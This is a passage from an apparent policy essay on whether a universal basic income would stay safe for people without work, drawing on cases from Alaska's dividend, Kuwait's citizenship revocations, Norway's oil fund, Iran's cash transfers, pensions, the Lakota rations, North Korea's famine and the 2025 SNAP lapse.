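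In 2025 six negotiators from the two chambers of Alaska's legislature agreed on a $1,000 dividend (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD, vote expected as soon as Tuesday*, 2025). The governor could reduce the amount but not increase it. After inflation, it was the lowest dividend in the programme's history, according to Sorrell (*Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD*, 2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy then vetoed $50.6 million of school funding. In a video quoted by Radio Kenai (*Dunleavy Signs $14.7 Billion Alaska Budget, Vetoes $50 million From Education Funding*), he blamed falling oil prices and said the state did not have enough money for all its obligations. Cutting dividends by $50.6 million instead would have cost each recipient about $84.

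That August the legislature overrode the governor's veto of public school funding by 45 votes to 14. It needed exactly 45, and it had not overridden a spending veto since 1987 (Petersburg Pilot, *Alaska lawmakers override governor's veto of public school funding*, 2025). Senator Robert Myers complained that Alaska had spent 50 years setting up its government "to fight over the money", and that there was no money left to fight over (Sabbatini, *Alaska Legislature adjourns a day early in smoothest ending in 20 years*).

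A year later Alaska had more oil revenue because the war in the Persian Gulf had raised oil prices. Alaskans had caused neither this windfall nor the earlier shortage. Schools were due to receive an extra $115 million (Smith, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, 2026), though the war also made fuel much more expensive for rural schools (Office of the Alaska Governor, *Governor Dunleavy Signs FY 2027 Budget with Expanded Support for School Infrastructure*, 2026). The legislature kept the dividend at $1,000 but added $200 for energy costs, and nearly 600,000 people qualified (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

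Alaska's politics partly match what Duvenaud predicts. The total money available depends heavily on events outside the state, and larger dividends leave less for schools. But because everyone eligible gets the same amount, Alaskans argue about how large it should be, as the models of equal grants imply, and have not split into groups that each demand a larger dividend for themselves.

Alaska could also pay for government through a statewide income or sales tax, but it has had no income tax since 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that cutting dividends to pay for government is hardest on middle- and lower-income families. A family of four loses $4,000 when each person's dividend falls by $1,000. That is 10 per cent of a $40,000 income but 1 per cent of a $400,000 income, so richer Alaskans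 have a reason to prefer a lower dividend to an income tax.

The dividend does not seem to have reduced employment. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that matched its labour market before 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job did not fall relative to this mix, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think some people cut their hours while others found work because recipients spent their dividends locally. Unlike most trials, this study covers a whole population. But oil buyers and financial markets outside Alaska supplied most of the money, so the study has the same limitation as the Kenyan trial.

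### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state that doesn't need its people's taxes will stop looking after them. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have poor citizens but provide most people with far more than subsistence. Gulf rulers share oil income through public-sector jobs, free health care and cheap housing and energy. In 2011 Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (then about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year. Kuwait has no personal income tax, so its rulers were supporting people whose taxes they did not need.

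Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kuwait's migrants are a difficult case for this view. They make up around 70 per cent of the population and 85 per cent of the workforce, according to an expert whom UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2026) quotes. Yet since July 2025 migrants in the private sector have needed their employer's permission to leave the country, and Kuwait reportedly deported around 40,000 migrants that year. Committee members also criticised the kafala system, which ties a migrant's right to stay to a sponsor. (Kuwait's delegation denied that the country uses it, and said 27,100 workers had exercised their right to change employers.)

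Kuwait needs migrants as a group but can replace almost any one of them with someone else from abroad. Citizens are less important to the economy than migrants, yet live much better. Being needed therefore gives people leverage mainly when they are hard to replace or can stop work together. In Kuwait, citizenship has been worth more than being needed, at least for those who have been able to keep it.

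### Kuwait's revocations of citizenship

Kuwait's Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah came to power in December 2023, and his government began a campaign to revoke citizenships in March 2024. In May he dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. According to a count of official decrees cited in New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, the state had revoked the citizenship of 71,059 people, or 4.6 per cent of all citizens, by 15 April 2026. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total could be 250,000 to 300,000 including dependants, which would be about one citizen in six to one in five.

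Official figures are lower and less recent. The interior minister said in August 2025 that the number was close to 50,000, and UN special rapporteur Alsalem's *Visit to Kuwait* (2026) gives a range of 40,000 to 60,000 for the same month. The government has continued to revoke citizenship, from more than 2,000 people in one batch in June 2026 (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026) and from another 33 in December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026).

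Most of the people who lost Kuwaiti citizenship had acquired it legally, though ministers presented the campaign as an attack on forgers and people who secretly held two nationalities. The largest group was women who had married Kuwaiti men and given up their original nationality, as the law required. The government also revoked the citizenship of artists it had naturalised for their achievements and of adults who had received it through Kuwaiti mothers.

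People who lose their citizenship can also lose their income. One retired civil servant went without her pension for more than six months, according to The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'*. New Lines Magazine interviewed a mother who lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives and expected to be unable to pay her rent. Kuwait's social affairs ministry promised that women who had become citizens through marriage would keep their benefits (The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025)). Kuwait's delegation told the UN committee in August 2026 that those affected could go on working and receiving pensions. Alsalem found that officials had applied such relief only "sporadically".

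The interior minister also made the promise conditional, saying in a television interview that women would get their privileges back only if they had a clean "security file". One woman, Iman, said publicly that she would recover her citizenship "through the law". The authorities then accused her of insulting the state, cut off her phone line and her access to government health care, and later deported her to Egypt without her children, according to Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*.

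Money is one possible motive for the campaign. If a fixed sum went equally to Kuwait's 1.545 million citizens, removing 71,059 of them would increase everyone else's share by about 5 per cent, and removing 300,000 would increase it by 24 per cent. Andrew McIntosh of the rights group Salam told Middle East Eye that the campaign was partly a way to maintain welfare and public employment without ruining the economy. Kuwaitis had made the zero-sum argument long before. Followers of a nativist politician who won a seat in parliament in 2012 accused members of Bedouin tribes of hiding their Saudi nationality "to seize Kuwait's wealth and resources".

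But the government would save little if it kept its promise to go on paying benefits, so money is probably not the whole explanation. Analysts quoted by The New Arab also suggest that the emir wants a smaller, more manageable electorate. Rulers have enlarged the electorate in the past. In the 1960s and 1970s a member of the ruling family registered large numbers of Bedouin as original citizens to win supporters in parliament, and the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975.

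The government also asked citizens to report forgers and dual nationals to a hotline. New Lines Magazine heard of a man whose late employer had falsely registered him as a son. He gave up any claim to the inheritance, but the employer's real sons kept demanding thousands of dinars for their silence. Duvenaud expects people on a basic income to see their neighbours as rivals, and with the hotline the state gave citizens a way to act on such rivalry.

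People who lose their citizenship have few ways to challenge the decision. No court can review it, according to Middle East Eye, and Alsalem doubts that the government's own grievance committee is independent. A May 2026 law also makes it easier to revoke the nationality of people who were Kuwaiti by origin (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, *Kuwait*, 2026). Naturalised citizens can no longer vote or stand for election (Arab Times, *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run*, 2026), and the Gulf Centre says the ban also covers their descendants. If the emir restores parliament, many of the people most at risk of losing citizenship will be unable to vote for its members.

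Kuwait supports the prediction that people will fight over membership when equal treatment protects only members. It is weaker evidence that recipients start such fights, because an emir who had suspended parliament led the campaign to revoke citizenship. Nativists had pushed for revocations for years without success while parliament was sitting.

### Norway, where democracy came first

Norway had a parliament in 1814, and all adults could vote by 1913. Oil companies found its first large oil field in 1969. By then the country also had independent courts, strong unions and a tax system that reached nearly everyone. Voters could decide what to do with the oil money before any ruler had grown rich on it.

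Norway chose to save most of its oil revenue. Its oil fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $350,000 for each resident. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline to spend only the fund's expected return over time, first set at 4 per cent a year and now at 3 per cent. The guideline is not in the constitution, and parliament can spend more in a recession. The money pays for public services, so nobody receives a cheque that officials could stop. Parties still argue about how much to spend, but every extra krone spent today also leaves less for their own voters later.

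Norway is a good but imperfect precedent for Goldstein and Salib's view that voters can keep control of income they do not produce. About four in five Norwegians aged 20 to 64 have jobs, and the country's oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending. Taxes cover most of the rest, so a government that ignored its people would soon run short of money.

### Whether oil causes autocracy

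Norway and Kuwait might differ because of what each country was like before it found oil. They might also be two extremes of a pattern in which oil harms democracy, which researchers call the political resource curse.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He compared democracy scores with oil exports as a share of the economy in 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. He found some support for three explanations: oil states tax people less and spend more on keeping them content, they can afford stronger security forces, and oil wealth does not bring the education and varied jobs that help people to organise.

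Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that researchers who compare countries can attribute to oil what is due to history. Kuwait's ruling family, for example, was in power long before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo assembled data on 168 countries, in some cases back to 1800, and examined whether each one became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They also compared resource-rich countries with countries without such resources in the same region. On average, they found that resource income did not make countries less democratic, and some of their results suggested that it helped democracy.

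The regional comparison is important because oil can harm a country by preventing improvement, which the country's own record would not show. Suppose that two dictatorships both score 2 out of 10 for democracy in 1950. One finds oil and still scores 2 in 2000, while the other has no oil and rises to 6. Without oil, the first country might also have risen to 6.

In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Andersen argued in reply that averaging over two centuries hides a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries until governments nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and allowed the effect of oil to differ between periods, oil was associated with less democracy after about 1980.

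This reply is fairly persuasive, since oil can hardly free a ruler from the need to tax people if foreign companies keep the profits. But it rests on only a few decades, in which democracy spread through Latin America and eastern Europe for reasons that may not have applied in the Gulf. Haber and Menaldo are right that oil did not create most of the autocracies that now depend on it. The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies, though Venezuela lost its democracy after four decades. That is a reason to introduce a basic income while elections still work.

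### Iran's cash transfers

Iran came closer to a national basic income than any other country. For decades its government had sold fuel, electricity and bread far below their market value. In December 2010 it raised these prices sharply, some of them severalfold overnight, and began paying 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for nearly every citizen. Afghan refugees did not qualify. The payments were worth more than a quarter of the median household's income. The government deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts before prices went up, so they could see that the money was real, but did not let them withdraw it until the day of the increase.

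Replacing cheap fuel with cash can leave everyone better off. Suppose a household buys 100 litres of petrol at 10 cents a litre when the state could export it for 60 cents. The state receives $10 and gives up $50. If the state instead charges 60 cents and pays the household $50 in cash, the household can still buy 100 litres and be as well off as before. If it buys only 80 litres, it has $12 more for other things, and the state exports the other 20 litres and still ends up with $10. Even people without jobs can increase the total in this way, by wasting less fuel.

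Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei followed the same Iranian households before and after the cash payments started. They found no sign that recipients worked less overall, and some sign that women and self-employed men worked more. Many Iranians had feared that the payments would make poor people idle.

Inflation then eroded the payment. The government kept it at 455,000 rials for years while prices rose, often by 30 per cent a year or more, and at that rate a fixed payment loses half its value in under three years. At the market exchange rate of early 2026, the original sum would have been worth about 30 cents. The government had also promised to pay out more than it collected from the higher prices, which added to its deficit and probably to inflation. When it asked better-off people to give up the payment in 2014, only about 2.4 million out of more than 70 million did.

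Later governments created new payments instead of restoring the old one. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices by at least half and promised to return the money to 60 million people. Protests broke out nationwide before most of those people had received anything, and security forces killed hundreds of protesters. In 2022 the government ended a subsidy for imported food and paid most people 3 or 4 million rials a month, leaving out the richest tenth. In January 2026, during mass protests over the cost of living, it announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials (about $7) a person for basic goods.

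The 2026 credit was worth 22 times the original payment in rials but less than a sixth of it in dollars. Growiec and colleagues' proposal to index a basic income to output would not have been enough, because Iran's output per person grew little while its prices soared. Indexing the payment to the cost of food and housing would have preserved what it could buy, but only if the state could afford it, and sanctions and falling oil exports had reduced the state's income.

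### Why pensions have lasted

Pensioners are the largest group of people who live mainly on state payments in rich democracies. The United States has paid monthly Social Security pensions since 1940 and has raised them automatically with prices since 1975. Trammell and Ho cite such transfers as a reason for optimism about people who cannot sell their labour. Whether a universal basic income would be as safe depends on why pensions have survived.

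One explanation is that pensioners vote. In the 2024 US presidential election, about 75 per cent of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security helped make older people politically active by giving them more free time and an income to defend. Poorer pensioners, who depended on it most, were more likely than richer ones to take action over it. These pensioners were a little like Duvenaud's full-time activists, but they were mostly defending a programme they shared.

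Votes cannot fully explain why states pay pensions, since dictatorships pay them too. In 2004 Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared public spending in democracies and non-democracies. After adjusting for income and the age of the population, they found that democracies did not spend noticeably more on pensions.

Past contributions may also protect pensions, because workers feel that they have paid for them. Franklin Roosevelt reportedly said he had included payroll contributions so that no politician could ever scrap the programme. They give less legal protection than he hoped, as Ephram Nestor discovered when he lost his pension. They are also unnecessary. New Zealand has paid a pension since 1977 to nearly everyone over the qualifying age who has lived there long enough, whether or not they ever had a job. (Between 1985 and 1998 it took back part of the money from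 pensioners with higher incomes.)

The expectation of growing old seems more important. A worker who pays for pensions at 40 expects to draw one at 70, and in the meantime does not have to support their parents alone. By contrast, few taxpayers expect to need cash aid for poor families. The US federal grant for that aid has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996, so inflation has halved its value. This comparison does not isolate the effect of taxpayers' expectations, because poor parents also vote less than pensioners and many voters think these parents ought to work.

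A UBI would share the first advantage, since its recipients would be a majority of voters. People who had never worked would lack the second, though they might feel entitled to a share of the country's land or of what earlier generations built. A UBI would have only part of the third. Everyone would receive it from birth, so nobody would have to imagine needing it. But the owners of machines would pay for it, and most of them would never expect to live on it, whereas with pensions the same people pay and receive at different ages.

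Pensions can be cut too. Many countries have raised the pension age, usually sparing people who have already retired. Greece had less choice after its debt crisis began in 2010, and it cut pensions repeatedly, some by 40 per cent or more, even though pensioners could vote and had paid contributions for decades.

### People who could still work

All these populations still depend on people who work. Alaskans and Norwegians mostly have jobs, migrants do much of the work in Kuwait, and younger workers pay for pensions. Oil income also depends on workers to find, pump and ship the oil, and on customers abroad who earn the money to buy it.

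Most recipients could also support themselves if they had to. An Alaskan on the 2026 minimum wage of $14 an hour could replace a $1,000 dividend with about 71 hours of work. Kuwaiti citizens who lost their benefits could in principle take some of the jobs that migrants do, though many are badly paid. Under full automation, machines would do those jobs. Pensioners have the fewest alternatives, but many have savings, a home or children with an income.

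The existing cases therefore provide little evidence of how many people would die if a state stopped paying a population that had no other livelihood. Politics may also be less calm than in these cases if people depended entirely on a basic income. Alaskans who lose an argument about the dividend can still earn a living from work, and few people would become full-time activists for an extra $200 a year.

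Iran and Greece let payments shrink when the state was short of money, and Alaska halved its dividend after oil prices fell. An automated economy could avoid this problem if machines made output grow quickly, because the state could then afford to pay everyone more. But wealth did not protect Kuwait's former citizens, even though outside estimates put the country's sovereign wealth fund at about $1 trillion, or roughly $650,000 per citizen.

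## Cases in which governments cut off food or income

In 1876 the Lakota relied on the US government for almost all their food, and in the early 1990s most city dwellers in North Korea depended on their government to the same degree. Americans who lost food benefits in 2025 and Europeans who have had benefits stopped by officials were less dependent on the state, but there is better evidence of how the loss affected them.

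### The Lakota and the Black Hills

In 1868 the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, signed a treaty with the United States that reserved about half of present-day South Dakota for them, including the Black Hills. Nobody could take this land unless three quarters of the adult men agreed. The Lakota could keep hunting outside the reservation while there were enough buffalo. The government wanted them to become farmers, and it promised anyone who could not feed themselves a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day for four years. These details come from the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), which FindLaw reproduces.

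The promise of food expired in 1872, but Congress kept spending more than $1 million a year to feed the Lakota because few of them could live by farming yet and buffalo were becoming scarce. Then an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, but Lakota leaders wanted at least $70 million. President Grant secretly decided that the army would stop keeping miners out.

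That winter, officials ordered the Lakota who were hunting outside the reservation to return by the end of January. The weather made this impossible, and the army went after them. The Lakota and their allies defeated George Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army took the horses and weapons of those who later surrendered. This left them, in the court's words, "completely dependent for survival on rations".

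In August 1876 Congress voted to stop paying for the Lakota's food unless they gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds. A commission arrived in September with an agreement already written and told the chiefs that the United States no longer owed them rations. Only 10 per cent of the adult men signed, but Congress made the agreement law in February 1877. In return for the land, the Lakota would receive food until they could support themselves, on condition that their children went to school and that people with good farmland worked it.

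The government had taken away the Lakota's means of hunting before it threatened to cut off their food, so it could not claim to be merely ending a gift, though many members of Congress saw rations as one. The court quotes a historian who found that people on some reservations were starving or close to it in each of the 25 years after the Civil War.

Most Lakota were not US citizens until 1924 and could not vote. They could not sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a special law in 1920, and they lost their first case in 1942. In 1980, 103 years after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them compensation. It accepted a lower court's finding that the conditions on rations were "an attempt to coerce the Sioux into capitulating to congressional demands". The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus 5 per cent interest a year, or about $105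 million. The Sioux have refused the money, which had grown to more than $2 billion according to Jace Weaver's introduction to Blackmun's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

### Hunger without a shortage

The United States had plenty of food in 1876. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve without a general shortage if they lose their entitlement to food, meaning their legal means of getting it, such as growing it, buying it or receiving it from the state. A labourer who earns 30 rupees a month can buy 30 kilos of rice at one rupee a kilo. If the price triples and the wage stays the same, the labourer can buy only ten, however good the harvest was.

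Sen's best-known example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. By his figures, the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and larger than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice much faster than farm labourers' wages. The economists Peter Bowbrick and Cormac Ó Gráda think Sen trusted unreliable harvest figures and so underestimated the shortage. If they are right, Bengal is a poor example of his theory but doesn't refute it, because Sen never denied that a shortage could cause a famine. A shortage also doesn't explain why labourers starved while landowners did not.

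People who live only on a basic income have no other means of buying food. If someone's payment stopped, that person would be unable to buy food even if automated farms were producing record harvests.

### North Korea's ration system

In North Korea's cities, the state was almost the only affordable source of food. Its Public Distribution System supplied grain to between 60 and 70 per cent of the population, usually every two weeks (Haggard and Noland 2007, *Famine in North Korea*). In 1992 the state sold rice for 0.08 won a kilo. The market price was 25 won, about a third of an average monthly wage. Most other people lived on cooperative farms, which kept part of each harvest.

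Rations depended on age and occupation. Heavy labourers officially received 800 grams a day, office workers 600, and elderly or disabled people 300. Political status affected rations indirectly, by influencing what job people got and where they could live. The ruling party classified families as "core", "wavering" or "hostile" according to their background, and the hostile class included the families of rich peasants and people with a clear religious identity. The state moved hostile families to remote areas, while core families had a better chance of living in the capital, Pyongyang.

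North Korea's government blamed the famine on the floods of 1995, but it had been cutting rations for years, by 10 per cent after Soviet aid ended in 1987 and by another 10 per cent in 1992. Refugees told researchers from Johns Hopkins University that their rations averaged 150 grams a day in 1994 and 30 grams in 1997. A person needs about 450 grams of grain a day to get a minimum of 1,600 calories. The refugees came largely from the worst-hit provinces, but the government's figures also show rations below that minimum.

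To collect more grain from farmers, officials cut a farmer's yearly ration from 167 to 107 kilos in 1995. Farmers apparently responded by eating or hiding the crop before officials could collect it, and about half of the next maize harvest went missing. City workers had no grain to hide, and once their factories stopped, they could not withhold their labour either. In one survey, 89 per cent of refugees said cities suffered more than the countryside.

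Andrew Natsios, who later ran the US government's aid agency, thinks the state deliberately abandoned the north-east. According to a United States Institute of Peace summary of his findings, the state shut down the ration system there and kept food for the capital, essential workers and party officials. Haggard and Noland are less certain, because the government may have lacked the grain or the trains to help. But they find it suspicious that until 1997 the government made aid ships unload on the west coast, although few trains could reach the east.

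The ration figures only partly fit Natsios's account. In November 1997, Pyongyang received 9.9 kilos per person and South Hamgyong, in the north-east, received 6.7, but remote Chagang province received 10.5. From April to August 1998, no province received anything. People also could not recover their rations by obeying. The system rewarded loyalty, but when it collapsed, it also failed many people whom the regime considered loyal.

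The North Korean state made it harder for people to find food elsewhere. According to the Wilson Center's *How Did the North Korean Famine Happen*, ration cards were valid only in a person's home town. The authorities also detained people who travelled without permission to look for food.

Estimates of the death toll range from about 220,000, the government's figure, to 3.5 million, in a country of 22 million. The highest estimates assume that the whole country suffered as badly as the refugees' home areas. Haggard and Noland point out that about four million people had some protection because they lived in Pyongyang or served in the army. If 12 per cent of the other 18 million had died, as in the worst-hit province, the total would be just over two million, which they consider the absolute maximum. Their own estimate is 600,000 to one million. A 2011 US Census Bureau report, cited in Wikipedia's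 *North Korean famine* (2019), gives 500,000 to 600,000.

Foreign aid and a better harvest in 1998 ended the worst of the famine, but rations still had not returned to the minimum by 2004. People had learned to survive by trading, foraging, farming illegal plots or crossing into China, so they no longer relied on the state for all their food.

### Whether democracies avoid famine

Sen also argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. The government learns from newspapers that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to act. China had neither a free press nor competitive elections in 1958, when local officials exaggerated their harvests and the government went on taking grain from hungry villages. At least 30 million people died. India has had no famine close to that scale since independence in 1947.

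The claim depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Haggard and Noland list a famine in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, with 130,000 deaths. Sen regarded Maharashtra as a success because the government prevented a much larger disaster by giving millions of people paid work during a severe drought. The political scientist Olivier Rubin points to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died in food crises under elected governments.

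Sen acknowledged that democracies can tolerate hunger that kills people slowly. He and Jean Drèze estimated that, because India's everyday death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its famine. Newspapers report famines, but they rarely report that children are a little too thin every year. If Sen is right, voters would protect a basic income better against a sudden stop than against inflation or rules that removed a few people at a time.

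### American food benefits in November 2025

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, helps poorer Americans buy food. In 2025 it supported about 42 million people and cost roughly $8 billion a month, or $190 per person. Many recipients also had wages or other benefits.

Much of the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. The agriculture department had planned to keep SNAP going from its reserves, as in earlier shutdowns. On 25 October, according to Love, Norton and colleagues, it announced that it would not, arguing that the reserves could only supplement money Congress had already approved. The government then withheld food benefits for about two weeks, for the first time in the programme's history (Tufts Now's *SNAP Was Always There Until It Wasn't* (2025)).

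Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued, as did a group of households, churches and charities. Under pressure from two judges, the department agreed to use its reserves and offered first 50 and then 65 per cent of normal benefits. On 6 November a judge in Rhode Island ordered it to pay full benefits by the next day, calling its conduct "arbitrary and capricious" (JURIST, *US Supreme Court blocks order requiring full SNAP funding*, 2025). At least 20 states started to pay full benefits (Charalambous, *Timeline of the legal battle surrounding SNAP benefits funding*, 2025). The department then told them to undo the payments or face penalties.

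By then a Supreme Court justice had paused the order, and on 11 November the full court kept $4 billion on hold. The next day Congress reopened the government and funded SNAP until September 2026, making the case irrelevant before the courts had finally decided whether withholding the money was legal.

Both parties used the lapse in SNAP benefits against each other. Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate to reopen the government, and Democrats refused to provide enough unless Congress extended health insurance subsidies. The administration blamed Congress (The Dairy Site's *SNAP aid for 42 million Americans tied up in court fight* (2025)). President Trump wrote that benefits would resume only when Democrats reopened the government. Democrats accused him of using hunger as a weapon and proposed funding SNAP separately, but Senate Republican leaders blocked the proposal.

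The administration also told the Supreme Court that paying full benefits immediately might disrupt the deal to reopen the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Extends Pause on SNAP Food Aid as Families Wait* (2025). This was close to an admission that the missing benefits were putting pressure on legislators. Unlike the Lakota, the recipients could not meet the demand themselves, but they could vote, and each party wanted them to blame the other.

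The effects varied by state, and during the dispute some recipients had all their benefits while others had none (Fortune, 2025). In a monthly survey of more than 1,200 adults, the share of households without reliable access to enough food rose from 13 per cent in October to 16 per cent in November (Purdue University, 2025), then fell to 14 per cent in December (Purdue University, 2026). A three-point change is about the smallest that a survey of this size can reliably detect.

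In *SNAP recipients' experiences during the 2025 government shutdown*, Adams, Figueroa and Bean (2026) surveyed 55 caregivers in South Carolina, where benefits arrived up to 14 days late. About 44 per cent found new ways to get food, mostly through food banks and similar places, and some through relatives or friends. Others bought less food or postponed bills, and one wrote, "We have literally starved." The sample was small and not representative. Food banks could not have replaced SNAP for long, because SNAP normally provides nine meals for every one that food banks provide.

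No study has measured whether the lapse caused any deaths, and two weeks may be too short to detect an effect. The agriculture department has cancelled its annual survey of hunger. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cuts to SNAP, says this will make the harm harder to measure.

### New conditions on food benefits

More people have left SNAP since the shutdown than a temporary lapse could explain. The programme had 41.4 million recipients in August 2025 and 35.8 million a year later (Henderson, 2026, *SNAP Enrollment Drops 5.6 Million as Work Rules Take Hold*). A law from July 2025 requires more recipients to work. It will also make many states pay part of the cost of benefits, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warns in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* that some states may leave the programme.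 Some of the fall may have other causes, such as people finding better-paid jobs.

Earlier work rules did not lead more people to work. Adults without children could receive SNAP for only three months in three years unless they worked, trained or volunteered for 80 hours a month. The government suspended this rule after the 2008 financial crisis and later restored it in some counties before others. In *Screening Out the Needy*, Cai, Kim and Leung (2026) compared people aged 45 to 49, whom the rule covered, with people aged 50 to 55, who were exempt, in counties with and without the rule. The rule reduced participation in SNAP by 7 per cent but did not increase employment or earnings, and those who lost benefits tended to be poorer than those who kept them.

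In December 2025 the agriculture secretary also threatened to stop federal money for states, mostly led by Democrats, that refused to hand over data about recipients (The Independent). She said she wanted the data to find fraud, but the threat again put recipients' benefits at risk to influence politicians whom most recipients could not control.

### Benefit sanctions and deaths

Britain's benefit sanctions are penalties like the German ones. The number of jobseekers under sanction peaked at about 900,000 in 2013, according to *Navigating Personalised Support in Universal Credit*. Sanctioned jobseekers could apply for a smaller hardship payment, but officials did not have to grant it.

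*The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions*, a review of the quantitative research by Pattaro, Bailey and colleagues (2022), found that sanctions often get people into work sooner, but into worse jobs, and that people under sanction have more health problems and material hardship. Illness can also cause people to miss appointments and so be sanctioned, and much of the evidence on health cannot show which came first.

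Changes in the rules provide a fairer test, because they affect healthy and ill people alike. Britain requires lone parents to look for work once their youngest child reaches a certain age, and lowered that age from ten to seven in 2010 and to five in 2012. In *Effects of restrictions to Income Support on health of lone mothers*, Katikireddi, Molaodi and colleagues (2018) compared mothers newly affected by the change with others whose obligations stayed the same. The newly affected mothers' mental health got worse relative to the others'. Most of them had not lost any money, so this was an effect of the requirement and the threat behind it.

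The best evidence on deaths comes from two American trials in the 1990s, which randomly assigned families to ordinary welfare or to a new scheme with time limits, job training and rules that let families keep more of their benefits while working. In Florida, where most families could receive cash for only two years in any five, researchers later found a death rate about 16 per cent higher under the new scheme. In Connecticut, where the limit was 21 months, the estimated increase was 13 per cent but could easily have been due to chance. Both trials tested several reforms at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of losing money.

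The Dutch study *Health Effects of a Welfare Benefit Cut among Low-Income Retired Migrants* examined a reform that reduced benefits for pensioners who lived with other adults. The researchers compared changes in the health of those affected with changes among similar people. Average income fell by 13 per cent, and deaths rose by an estimated 8.1 per cent. If 30 in every 1,000 people would otherwise have died in a year, that means between two and three more deaths. The estimate for deaths comes from an additional analysis, so it needs confirmation from other studies.

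Losing a claim to benefits may also be harmful in other ways. Benjamin Barr and colleagues compared English local authorities that reassessed disabled people's fitness for work at different speeds. *UK Welfare Reform and Mental Health* reports six additional suicides and about 7,000 more antidepressant prescriptions for every 10,000 people reassessed. The study followed areas rather than individuals, so it cannot show that the people who died had been reassessed.

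Not every change in benefits affects health. *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Healthcare Use* (Päällysaho, 2026) compared unemployed Swedes just below and above the earnings level at which benefits stop rising, and found no evidence that more generous payments changed their use of health care. These people had recently had jobs and lived in a country with many other forms of support, so a small change in income probably matters much less to them than to a poor pensioner.

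### Votes, courts and other income

| People affected | Could they vote? | Did courts help in time? | Other food or income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakota, 1876–77 | Mostly not | No, they could not sue until 1920 | Almost none | They lost the Black Hills |
| North Korean city dwellers, 1990s | Only for approved candidates | No | Little at first, then markets and aid | Probably at least 500,000 deaths across the country |
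| SNAP recipients, 2025 | Most adults could | Partly, since some states paid before the Supreme Court's pause | Wages, relatives and food banks | A lapse of about two weeks and more hunger |
| People under benefit sanctions | Most could | Sometimes, on appeal | Hardship payments and relatives | Worse health and possibly more deaths |

Votes seem to have helped most when many people lost their benefits at once. Congress restored SNAP for 42 million people within two weeks, but work rules it had already passed later removed some of them. People under sanction are a small and unpopular group, and like Kuwait's former citizens, they can lose their income without most voters noticing. Elections also gave the two parties a reason to prolong the shutdown, since each hoped voters would blame the other.

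Courts can protect subsistence only if they act before people run out of food. A week after the lawsuit began, the Rhode Island judge ordered full payment, and some families received their money as a result. The Supreme Court then kept the other families waiting without deciding who was right. To protect people with no other income, a court would have to keep the payments going while it heard the case, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* required for individual welfare recipients.

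Other income probably made the biggest difference to how many people died. North Korea was also far poorer than the United States and did not have enough food, so comparing the two countries can't show how much democracy or other income mattered. But SNAP's $190 a month is only about a fifth of the $900 cost of subsistence in the earlier example, and people who lost it for two weeks still had to skip meals, postpone bills or borrow. If everyone had depended on the government for the whole $900, there would have been far fewer people to borrow from.

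## Surveys of zero-sum beliefs and support for redistribution

Years before Kuwait's government began revoking citizenships, nativists there accused Bedouin tribes of seizing the country's wealth. If people readily believe that other groups gain at their expense, they could find it hard to share a basic income even when there is enough for everyone. Surveys can measure how common this belief is and what the people who hold it want from the state.

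### Who thinks in zero-sum terms

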